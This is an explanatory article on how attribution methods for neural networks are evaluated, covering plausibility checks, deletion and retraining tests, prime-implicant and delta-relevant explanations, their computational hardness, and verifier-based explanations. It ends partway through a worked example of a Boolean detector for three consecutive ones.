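# Testing neural-network attribution methods on Boolean functions whose correct explanations are known

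## What attribution methods claim, and why their claims are hard to check

An attribution method assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for its importance to one decision of that model. Most of these models are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list ("wolf", "husky"). The class with the highest score is the decision. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the numbers below it and applies a fixed nonlinear rule, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified a photograph as a wolf. The numbers from an attribution method, together called a relevance map, offer a partial explanation. For a photograph,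 people usually view the map as a heatmap over the picture.

A much smaller example shows what such a map should look like. Suppose that a network returns 1 for any string with at least three ones in a row. It returns 1 for the string 01110010, which we call A, because of the ones at positions 2, 3 and 4, counting from the left. A relevance map for this decision is a list of eight numbers. Ideally, the numbers would be high at positions 2 to 4 and low elsewhere, including position 7, where the one is not part of the run. Anybody can check a map of A against the right answer, but nobody has the right answer for the wolf photograph, and much of the literature on evaluating attribution methods consists of attempts to manage without it.

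### The main families of methods

The simplest methods use the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to a given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The absolute values of those derivatives make up the saliency map.

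A derivative describes only small changes, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, so a gradient map gives x no importance at all, although at x = 0 the output would have been 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent" (for photographs, often a black image). It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

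IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution to x is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), which the paper calls completeness.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up a total, but it works backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) derives one version for a small example. In this version, the last unit's relevance is the output score. The procedure splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's contribution (its activation times the connecting weight), until it reaches the input. The total must stay the same from layer to layer, but Bach and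 colleagues state that different rules can meet this requirement and give different results.

Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used occlusion, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of the features and records the classifier's output on thousands of the resulting variants. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the relevance map.

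Shapley-value methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a form called SHAP, which reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. That change depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so a feature's final score is its average over all orders.

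These procedures can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number because it is the smaller of the two all along the path. The Shapley rule gives each number one half because neither can raise the minimum above 0 without the other. Both answers add up to 1 and have a sensible rationale, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

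### Maps that look right

The easiest way to check an attribution map is to look at it. Bach and colleagues present their heatmaps as a way for a human expert to verify a decision intuitively, and Lundberg and Lee support SHAP partly by citing user studies in which it agreed more closely with human intuition. As late as 2019, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues wrote in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that evaluation had mostly gone no further than comparison with human intuition.

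A human judge can assess an attribution map's plausibility, meaning whether it marks the parts of the input that a person would have used. Understanding why the model produced its output requires faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility and faithfulness coincide only when the model uses the input the way a person would.

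Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal. A faithful map for a husky in snow therefore marks the snow and not the dog. Someone who assumed that the classifier worked properly would consider that map poor and prefer a false one that traced the muzzle and ears. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's maps and 3 afterwards, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experimenters could count this as a success for LIME only because they had set up the classifier to rely on snow and so knew what a correct map should show.

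Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also warn that an object's edges can be visually appealing even when they have nothing to do with the prediction. They cite a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised the parameters of trained networks and found that certain methods still produced visually identical maps, which therefore did not show what the networks had learned.

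Researchers can replace the human judge by drawing boxes around the objects beforehand and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside. This makes the judgement repeatable but no more faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also marks the leaf underneath. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may have made a mistake, but with a box around the butterfly, the attribution on the leaf would lower the method's score in either case.

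### Deletion tests

The other usual check does not rely on human opinion. The tester replaces the features that the map ranks highest with filler and measures the model's score, which should fall quickly if the map is right. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek et al., 2015) proposed an early version for images. An insertion test instead adds the top-ranked pixels to an empty image and measures the rise in the score.

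Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because they were unlike its training data.

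To address this, they proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. They tested it on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it held steady until the deletions reached the informative features. On photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking.

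Retraining takes computing time, and it also produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. If two features carry the same information, deleting one of them may not lower the new network's accuracy. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified a less obvious fault, which is that the position of the deleted pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the test blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to use the position of the hole instead. Accuracy does not fall, so the test gives the good map a low score. The effect is large on real data. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the masks, the black-and-white patterns of removed and kept pixels, for a set of small photographs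 in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full images.

The ROAD test fills the holes left by removed pixels with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, so that the holes are hard to spot. It skips the retraining, so it needs much less computation, and its results are more consistent. With a constant filler, the rankings of eight attribution methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first had a correlation of −0.01 with the rankings when the least relevant were removed first. The noisy average raised the correlation to 0.61.

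The shape of the removed region still affects both ROAR and ROAD scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished relevance maps. A blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, seemingly because both tests reward compact holes. When Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one randomly placed rectangle, though neither pattern depended on a model. It is therefore hard to know how much weight to put on any ROAR ranking, including the poor results for gradients.

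Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the filler. They also proved that this happens even for linear models, whose workings are fully visible. Take the score 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, which favours a method that multiplies gradient by input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by 1.5 on average for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which favours the plain gradient. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but 80% of an insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from normal data.

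### An unsettled question in 2026

Researchers still evaluate new methods with the same tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) evaluates its variant of Integrated Gradients using insertion and deletion, ROAD, and overlap with object outlines. It presents agreement among these tests as triangulation, but this would be more persuasive if each test were sound by itself. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual deletion scores may penalise a method unfairly, because the test removes different amounts of information depending on the method's map. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to treat no single metric as authoritative and to report where the metrics disagree.

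Shanklin and colleagues show that three established faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that choosing a criterion is not a neutral measurement decision. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), the underlying problem is the lack of ground-truth attributions, without which most metrics can roughly compare methods but cannot show how good any of them is.

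### Functions whose decisive inputs are known

One way to check an attribution method is to test it on a function for which we can work out, by reasoning alone, which inputs determine the output. The tester has a network compute that function, runs the attribution method on the network, and compares the resulting map with the known set of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar when they limited simple text classifiers to ten features per decision and found that LIME recovered over 90% of those features.

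Boolean functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and return zero or one, suit this purpose well. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) build their test data from them for this reason in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, and Macdonald and colleagues note that ReLU networks of moderate size can represent Boolean circuits. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so one can check the network on every one. This check is important because the known answers may otherwise describe the data and not the network. Schwenke and Atzmueller make this criticism of an earlier logical test, whose models had not fully learned the function. Once the network is right on all 256 strings, changing some bits of a string only produces another string on which its output is correct, so the objection about strange inputs is much weaker.

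The building blocks are three two-input functions called gates. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 if exactly one is.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Which inputs settle the output depends on the gate and also on the row. For AND at (1, 1), it takes both ones to guarantee the result, while at (0, 1) the zero is enough by itself. For XOR it always takes both inputs: if one of them is a coin toss, so is the output. (On zeros and ones AND is simply the minimum, the function on which integrated gradients and the Shapley rule parted ways.)

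OR at (1, 1) is a harder case, because either input alone would make the output 1. A correct map might mark the first input, the second, or both, and the truth table does not determine which. Choosing requires a definition of correctness, and existing criteria can disagree. Two of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues compare are sufficiency (the marked inputs preserve the output when all others are deleted) and comprehensiveness (the output falls when the marked inputs are deleted). Suppose the circuit is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), all four inputs are 1, and deleting an input means setting it to 0. Marking x₁ and x₂ satisfies sufficiency but not comprehensiveness, because either pair, x₁ and x₂ or x₃ and x₄, can keep the output at 1 on its own. Marking x₁ and x₃ satisfies comprehensiveness but not sufficiency, because deleting either the marked inputs or the unmarked ones makes both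 ANDs 0.

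## The smallest set of inputs that settles the output

Logic has a definition of a correct explanation that applies to any Boolean function. A set of input positions is sufficient for a decision if holding them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever the other positions contain. For OR at (1, 1), either input alone is sufficient. Logicians call such a set an implicant, and researchers who study explanations often call it a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation".

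A function with three inputs shows more of what can happen. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use

Φ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃),

where NOT swaps 0 and 1. At the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1 for two separate reasons. The zero at position 3 makes the right-hand part true, so {3} is a sufficient set. The ones at positions 1 and 2 make the left-hand part true, so {1, 2} is another. Adding positions to a sufficient set never spoils it, which means that {1, 3} is sufficient as well, and so is the whole input. Since the whole input is sufficient for every decision of every function, the definition needs a second condition to keep out padding. A prime implicant is a sufficient set from which one cannot drop any position. Here {3} and {1, 2} qualify, but {1, 3} does not, because position 1 is superfluous.

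A prime implicant need not be the smallest sufficient set. {1, 2} has no superfluous position, but {3} is also sufficient and is half the size. The smallest set also need not be unique, as OR at (1, 1) shows. Wäldchen and colleagues consider this appropriate, since an input can contain redundant pieces of evidence that are each sufficient alone. The definitions also work when the output is 0. At (0, 1, 1), the zero at position 1 makes the left-hand part false and the one at position 3 makes the right-hand part false, so {1, 3} is the only prime implicant.

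### Relaxing certainty to a probability

Sufficiency is a worst-case requirement, because a set fails if any way of filling the free positions changes the output. In a photograph, an attacker can often change a classifier's decision by altering one small region, even one away from the object. A sufficient set must include part of every such region, so it covers much of the picture even when the object is small and no longer pinpoints what mattered.

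*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model has 1,000 binary inputs. The first has weight 1,000, each of the others has weight 1, and the model returns 1 if the weighted sum reaches 1,250. If every input is 1, guaranteeing the output requires fixing the first input and any 250 others. But if one fixes only the first input and tosses a coin for each of the rest, about 500 of them come up 1, and the chance of getting fewer than 250 is below one in a million. The guarantee therefore requires 250 extra inputs, chosen arbitrarily, to rule out a very unlikely outcome.

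Wäldchen and colleagues have a second reason for relaxing the requirement, which is that practice is already probabilistic. Heuristics for finding important inputs, and the tests that compare those heuristics, estimate the expected change in the output by sampling the positions outside the chosen set. So they define a set S as δ-relevant for the input x if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

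where y is a random string. In their analysis each free position is an independent fair coin toss, though other fill-in distributions are possible. With δ = 1 the definition gives back the sufficient sets.

For the three-input function, one can work out the probability for every set by counting. Both inputs in the table have output 1.

| Positions held fixed | Probability of output 1 at (1, 1, 0) | Probability of output 1 at (1, 1, 1) |
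|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1, 1), a threshold of δ = 0.9 requires positions 1 and 2, while a threshold of 0.7 requires only one of them. At 0.6, the empty set is enough, because a random string gives 1 at least 60% of the time. The definition of the correct answer must therefore include δ.

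The last column also shows that fixing another input can lower the probability, whereas a sufficient set stays sufficient when inputs are added. Fixing position 1 gives a probability of 3/4, but fixing position 3 as well lowers it to 1/2, because a one at position 3 counts against the output 1. Wäldchen and colleagues compare this to a photograph of a cat and a dog that a classifier labels "cat". Adding the dog's pixels to a set that covers the cat makes the set less relevant to that label.

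### Distortion and rate

Macdonald and colleagues express the same idea in a form that also covers classifiers with graded scores. They define the distortion of a set S as half the expected squared change in the output when one keeps the input on S and fills in the rest at random:

D(S) = E[½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

If outputs are only 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the output changes and 0 when it does not. Its expected value is then the probability of a change, so

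D(S) = (1 − P)/2,

where P is the probability that the output stays the same. A set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2.

The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set of fixed positions whose distortion is at most ε. The name comes from the theory of lossy data compression, which studies how short a description can be for a given reconstruction error. Here the fixed positions are the description. At (1, 1, 1), fixing nothing gives a distortion of 3/16, fixing the best single position gives 1/8, and fixing positions 1 and 2 gives 0. R(ε) is therefore 2 when ε is below 1/8, 1 when ε is at least 1/8 but below 3/16, and 0 when ε is at least 3/16.

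*Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* (Macdonald, 2020) interprets a relevance map as a greedy strategy for calculating R(ε), in which one fixes the highest-ranked position first, then the next, and measures the distortion at each step. In the example, a map that ranks positions 1 and 2 above position 3 is optimal at every step, while a map that starts with position 3 raises the distortion from 3/16 to 3/8.

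For some inputs, however, no map can give the optimal set at every threshold δ. The sets that come from a ranking are nested, each containing the one before, but Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a slight change in δ can replace the optimal set with one that does not overlap with it. No ranking can then give the optimal set at both thresholds.

They prefer sets to graded scores because a set has a clear meaning, whereas there is no agreed interpretation of a relevance score of, say, 0.4. They add that many applications eventually apply a threshold to the scores, for instance to outline tumour cells. They claim that any good explanation should contain a small δ-relevant set, so that a reader can conclude that the decision would probably stay the same if those inputs were kept fixed. They do not claim that such a set is a complete explanation for a human.

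### Anchors and sufficient explanations

Two practical methods search for nearly the same set. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had developed LIME, proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "positions 1 and 2 are both 1", and that keeps the model's decision the same with probability at least δ. Among these rules, the method looks for the one with the largest coverage, which is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. Under uniform filling, a rule that fixes |S| bits has coverage 2^(−|S|), so the anchor with the largest coverage fixes the smallest δ-relevant set. In practice, the method uses random changes near the input instead of uniform filling.

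Sufficient explanations, which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2019, apply to a model with a continuous score and a cut-off, such as a logistic regression that outputs yes above 0.5. The chosen inputs must keep the expected score on the same side of the cut-off. If the model's output is 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of a 1. With uniform filling, the task is then the same as finding a small set with δ = ½, except that a sufficient explanation may include only inputs that individually support the decision. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their hardness results extend to both methods.

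### Why nobody can compute the optimum in general

An exhaustive search has to check every set and, for each set, every way of filling the free positions. Each position can be in one of three states (fixed, free with a 0, or free with a 1), so d inputs have 3^d combinations. For 8 bits that is 6,561, which a computer can check immediately. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which would give about 10^374 combinations even if each pixel could only be black or white.

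Complexity theory can show that no shortcut avoids this kind of growth in every case. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of zeros and ones to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the certificate. SAT is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ.

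PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. A single assignment cannot certify that. NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing a certificate and checking it with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. The search for a δ-relevant set is such a problem, because one can guess a set of at most k positions and then use the oracle to check whether enough of the fillings preserve the output.

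Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for this class for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, meaning it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else there. They start from a known complete problem, which is to decide whether one can choose values for the first k variables of a formula so that most assignments to the rest make it true. But someone looking for a δ-relevant set can choose only which positions to fix, because the input already determines their values. The proof therefore duplicates each of the k variables and sets one copy to 0 and the other to 1, so that choosing which copy to fix amounts to choosing the variable's value.

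At δ = 1 the check is simpler, because a single filling that changes the output shows that a set is not sufficient. Deciding whether a sufficient set of size k exists is then Σ₂ᴾ-complete, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy.

Part of the difficulty for δ < 1 comes from borderline cases that hardly matter in practice. Telling a probability of exactly 0.9 from one just below it may require an exact count. If either answer is acceptable when the true probability lies between δ − γ and δ, random sampling can judge any given set. For γ = 0.1, the bound of Wäldchen and colleagues shows that 220 random fillings are enough to keep the chance of error below one third, and repeating the test can make that chance as small as needed.

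Sampling does not make the search over sets easier, though. An algorithm that always returns all d positions gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP, even with the margin γ. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. The theorem therefore rules out even guarantees that barely improve on the trivial factor of d.

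### A satisfiability problem in disguise

The proof of this second theorem hides a SAT problem inside an explanation problem. Take a formula Φ with d variables and build the larger function

Φ′ = Φ(u₁, …, u_d) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v_M),

in which each uᵢ is the AND of its own group of q input bits. The decision to explain is the one for the input that consists entirely of ones.

Fixing all the bits in a group keeps the corresponding uᵢ at 1. Freeing them almost always makes uᵢ 0, because q coin tosses all come up 1 with a probability of only 2^(−q). Choosing which groups to fix is therefore practically the same as choosing an assignment for Φ. For example, suppose Φ is (u₁ OR u₂) AND (NOT u₁). Fixing both groups keeps both variables at 1, which makes the formula false. Fixing the group behind u₂ and freeing the one behind u₁ produces the assignment (0, 1) with high probability, which makes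 the formula true. The construction thus depends on the fact that adding positions to a set can make it less relevant.

The long AND guarantees that Φ′ returns 1 for the input of all ones, even where Φ does not. It also offers another way to secure the output, but this requires fixing every v, which is a very large number of inputs. If even one v is free, the AND is 0 at least half the time.

For example, let Φ have 10 variables, with δ = 0.9, q = 7 and M = 7,001, for a total of 7,071 input bits. If some assignment satisfies Φ, fixing the groups of the variables that equal 1 in that assignment takes at most 70 positions and keeps the output at 1 with probability at least 1 − 10 × 2^(−7), or about 0.92. If no assignment satisfies Φ, only the long AND can produce a 1. Any set of up to 7,000 positions leaves at least one v free, so it preserves the output with probability at most ½. The smallest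 0.9-relevant set therefore has either at most 70 positions or more than 7,000.

If a fast algorithm always came within a factor of √7,071 ≈ 84 of the optimum, it would return a number below 5,900 in the first case and above 7,000 in the second, so its output would show whether Φ is satisfiable. The construction works for formulas of any length, and its size grows only polynomially, so the algorithm would solve SAT in general, not just for 10-variable formulas, which are easy to check directly. A smaller α requires a longer AND, which widens the gap between the two cases.

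Finding the smallest set is also hard when the function is a neural network, because networks can simulate Boolean circuits. According to Wäldchen and colleagues, networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent the hard cases, so limiting the layers and weights would not remove the difficulty.

These theorems concern the worst case, such as a network built to encode a SAT formula. They do not show that the problem is hard for a network trained on photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues accept that subtler restrictions, based on the structure of real data, might make the problem manageable, but they consider that structure too poorly understood to support a guarantee.

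Macdonald and colleagues instead use a heuristic they call Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE). RDE gives each input a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, instead of marking it as fixed or free, and uses the score to mix the input with random noise. A score of 1 preserves the value and a score of 0 replaces it with noise. RDE then uses gradient descent to search for scores that make D(s) + λ(s₁ + … + s_d) small, where a larger λ favours shorter explanations. To estimate the distortion without sampling, RDE passes the mean and variance of the noisy input through the network layer by layer, treating the values in each layer as if they were normally distributed. The resulting relevance map is based on a clear objective, but RDE is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

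### Choosing a function whose optimum is visible

Exhaustive search can find the smallest sufficient sets for a function of 8 bits. For larger inputs, a tester cannot expect to compute these sets for an arbitrary circuit and has to start with a function whose form shows them. Macdonald does this with a Boolean function whose prime implicants are known. A detector of consecutive ones is suitable because the run of ones is the sufficient set.

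Knowing the prime implicants is enough to find the smallest set only when δ = 1. In the three-input example at (1, 1, 1), the formula shows that fixing positions 1 and 2 guarantees the output, but we have to count to find that fixing position 1 alone preserves it three times out of four. If the benchmark uses a lower δ, the tester also needs a function whose satisfying strings are easy to count.

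How much of the problem is tractable depends on the kind of model. Subercaseaux and colleagues collect the known results for neural networks, linear models and decision trees (flow charts that check one feature at a time).

| Model | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest δ-relevant set for δ < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | NP^PP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| Decision tree | NP-hard | no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and hard to approximate |
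| Linear model | polynomial time | hard to compute exactly, but efficient if δ may shift slightly |

The row for decision trees is perhaps the most surprising, since people often choose trees because they are easy to interpret. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that for δ < 1 it is hard to find even a δ-relevant set that contains no smaller δ-relevant set. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the result on approximation to trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Counting is easy for a tree, so the difficulty comes only from searching over sets.

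For linear models under uniform filling, the search is easy too. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision and prove that the best set of size k consists of the top k. Exact probabilities are still hard to compute, so their algorithm estimates them by sampling. It picks its threshold at random from a narrow interval around δ, which makes a borderline case unlikely.

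The problem is also harder because attribution methods explain one decision at a time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of features that preserve a model's decisions on average over all inputs. When the fill-in distribution is a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest such set to within a constant factor, even for neural networks. For a single decision, the paper proves that no bounded approximation is possible.

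Writing a Boolean function in a different form can also make it easier to analyse. The best-known example is the ordered binary decision diagram, which *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) uses to compute explanations. It is like a decision tree, except that every path tests the variables in the same order and branches can merge. For the three-input function, the diagram first tests x₁. If x₁ is 1, it tests x₂, and if x₂ is also 1, the output is 1. In all other cases, it tests x₃ and outputs the opposite value.

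To test whether a set is sufficient, one follows only the matching arrow at each fixed variable and both arrows at each free one. The set is sufficient if no route ends at the wrong output. One can find a prime implicant by starting with the whole input and dropping each position whose removal leaves the set sufficient. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that this takes polynomial time. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) reports that listing the explanations of a decision took less than 0.074 seconds for every diagram in its experiments, including one with 284 nodes. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) mentions similar polynomial-time results for d-DNNF, a broader class of restricted circuits.

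A decision diagram also lets one count satisfying strings in time proportional to its size, and so compute the exact probability for any proposed set. Finding the smallest δ-relevant set is harder. Algorithms for prime implicants can split the problem in two because a set without position j is sufficient exactly when it is sufficient both for xⱼ = 0 and for xⱼ = 1. Wäldchen and colleagues note that this equivalence fails for δ-relevance. In the three-input function, fixing position 1 at (1, 1, 1) preserves the output with probability 1 when x₃ is 0 and ½ when x₃ is 1. The average is 3/4, so the set meets a threshold of δ = 3/4 overall but not when x₃ is 1.

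Converting circuits into diagrams does not avoid the hardness theorems in general. It is easy to check whether a diagram's function is satisfiable, so a fast way to convert arbitrary circuits would again solve SAT quickly.

### Verified explanations of trained networks

Designed functions would be less necessary if software could find the smallest sufficient sets for ordinary trained networks. Several groups have worked on this, usually using a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the network's decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the standard procedure. It starts with all the features in the set and frees them one at a time, using the verifier to check whether those still in the set guarantee the decision. If they do, the feature stays free. If not, it returns to the set.

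The guarantee normally holds only while the free features stay within some radius ε of their original values, whereas a sufficient set in the full sense must fix the output whatever values those features take. Even with a perfect verifier, the resulting set has no superfluous features but may be much larger than the smallest sufficient set.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, measured this second difference on nine tabular datasets. On the reoffending dataset COMPAS, the smallest sets contained 19.7% of the features on average. The one-by-one procedure produced sets with 31.5% of the features when it took them in their listed order and 23.7% in order of sensitivity.

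Refaeli and colleagues could find the smallest sufficient sets because their networks add up the outputs of small subnetworks that each take only a few features as input. They also prove that if these groups of features can overlap freely, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard as for general networks, even when group size is capped. The problem becomes manageable when the overlaps do not link many features together.

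For ordinary image classifiers, the verifier often runs out of time. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested networks with between 20 and about 230,000 ReLU units. On the largest, the standard procedure took about four hours per image for handwritten digits and seven hours for small colour photographs, averaged over three images each. For the digits, it kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no altered image that changed the decision, and kept those pixels only because the verifier could not rule one out within 60 seconds. The set is sufficient within the chosen radius, but nobody knows how many of its pixels are unnecessary.

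De Palma and colleagues therefore propose sorting pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved dispensable, those for which it has found a change of decision, and those still undecided. Their procedure lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks as well, which makes it easier to find altered images that change the decision. On the same digits, it took about 74 minutes per image, found such changes for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided.

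*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a less precise verifier to gain speed. It calculates cautious bounds on the network's output and uses them to free many features at once. For one network that recognises traffic signs, its sets averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds to produce, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier tool. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. FAME's sets are minimal only relative to the cautious bounds, so a more precise verifier might remove further features.

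Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compute logical formulas instead of sets of features. A formula can express a relation between features, such as a limit on their sum, so it can cover more inputs than a list of fixed values. Kolárik and colleagues fixed some of the internal units in the on or off state they have for the given input, which made it possible to explain networks with many more layers than before. They tested up to 14 layers of 50 units, whereas the earlier direct method timed out at four layers or fewer. However, the formulas can take up megabytes and need further processing before a person can understand them.

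All these networks are small by 2026 standards. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces verifier calls to a logarithmic number for networks that process each feature separately, but acknowledges that verification queries in general "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

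## Worked example: finding three ones in a row

The block detector returns 1 if a string contains at least k ones in a row and 0 if it does not. With eight bits and k = 3, a run of three can occupy six places, or windows: positions 1 to 3, positions 2 to 4, and so on up to positions 6 to 8. The output is 1 when all three bits of some window are 1, so the function is an OR over the windows of an AND within each window:

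Φ(x) = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR … OR (x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈)

A run of four or more ones fills more than one window, but the output is the same because the OR is true if any window is filled.

The example comes from a figure in which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate relevant inputs with a detector for three zeros in a row, also on eight bits. Their input is 01000010, and a box marks the zeros at positions 3 to 5. Those three bits alone determine the output. They note in the caption that the choice is not unique, since positions 4 to 6 also hold three zeros. Swapping zeros and ones turns their detector into the one above and leaves every count the same.

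### Counting the strings

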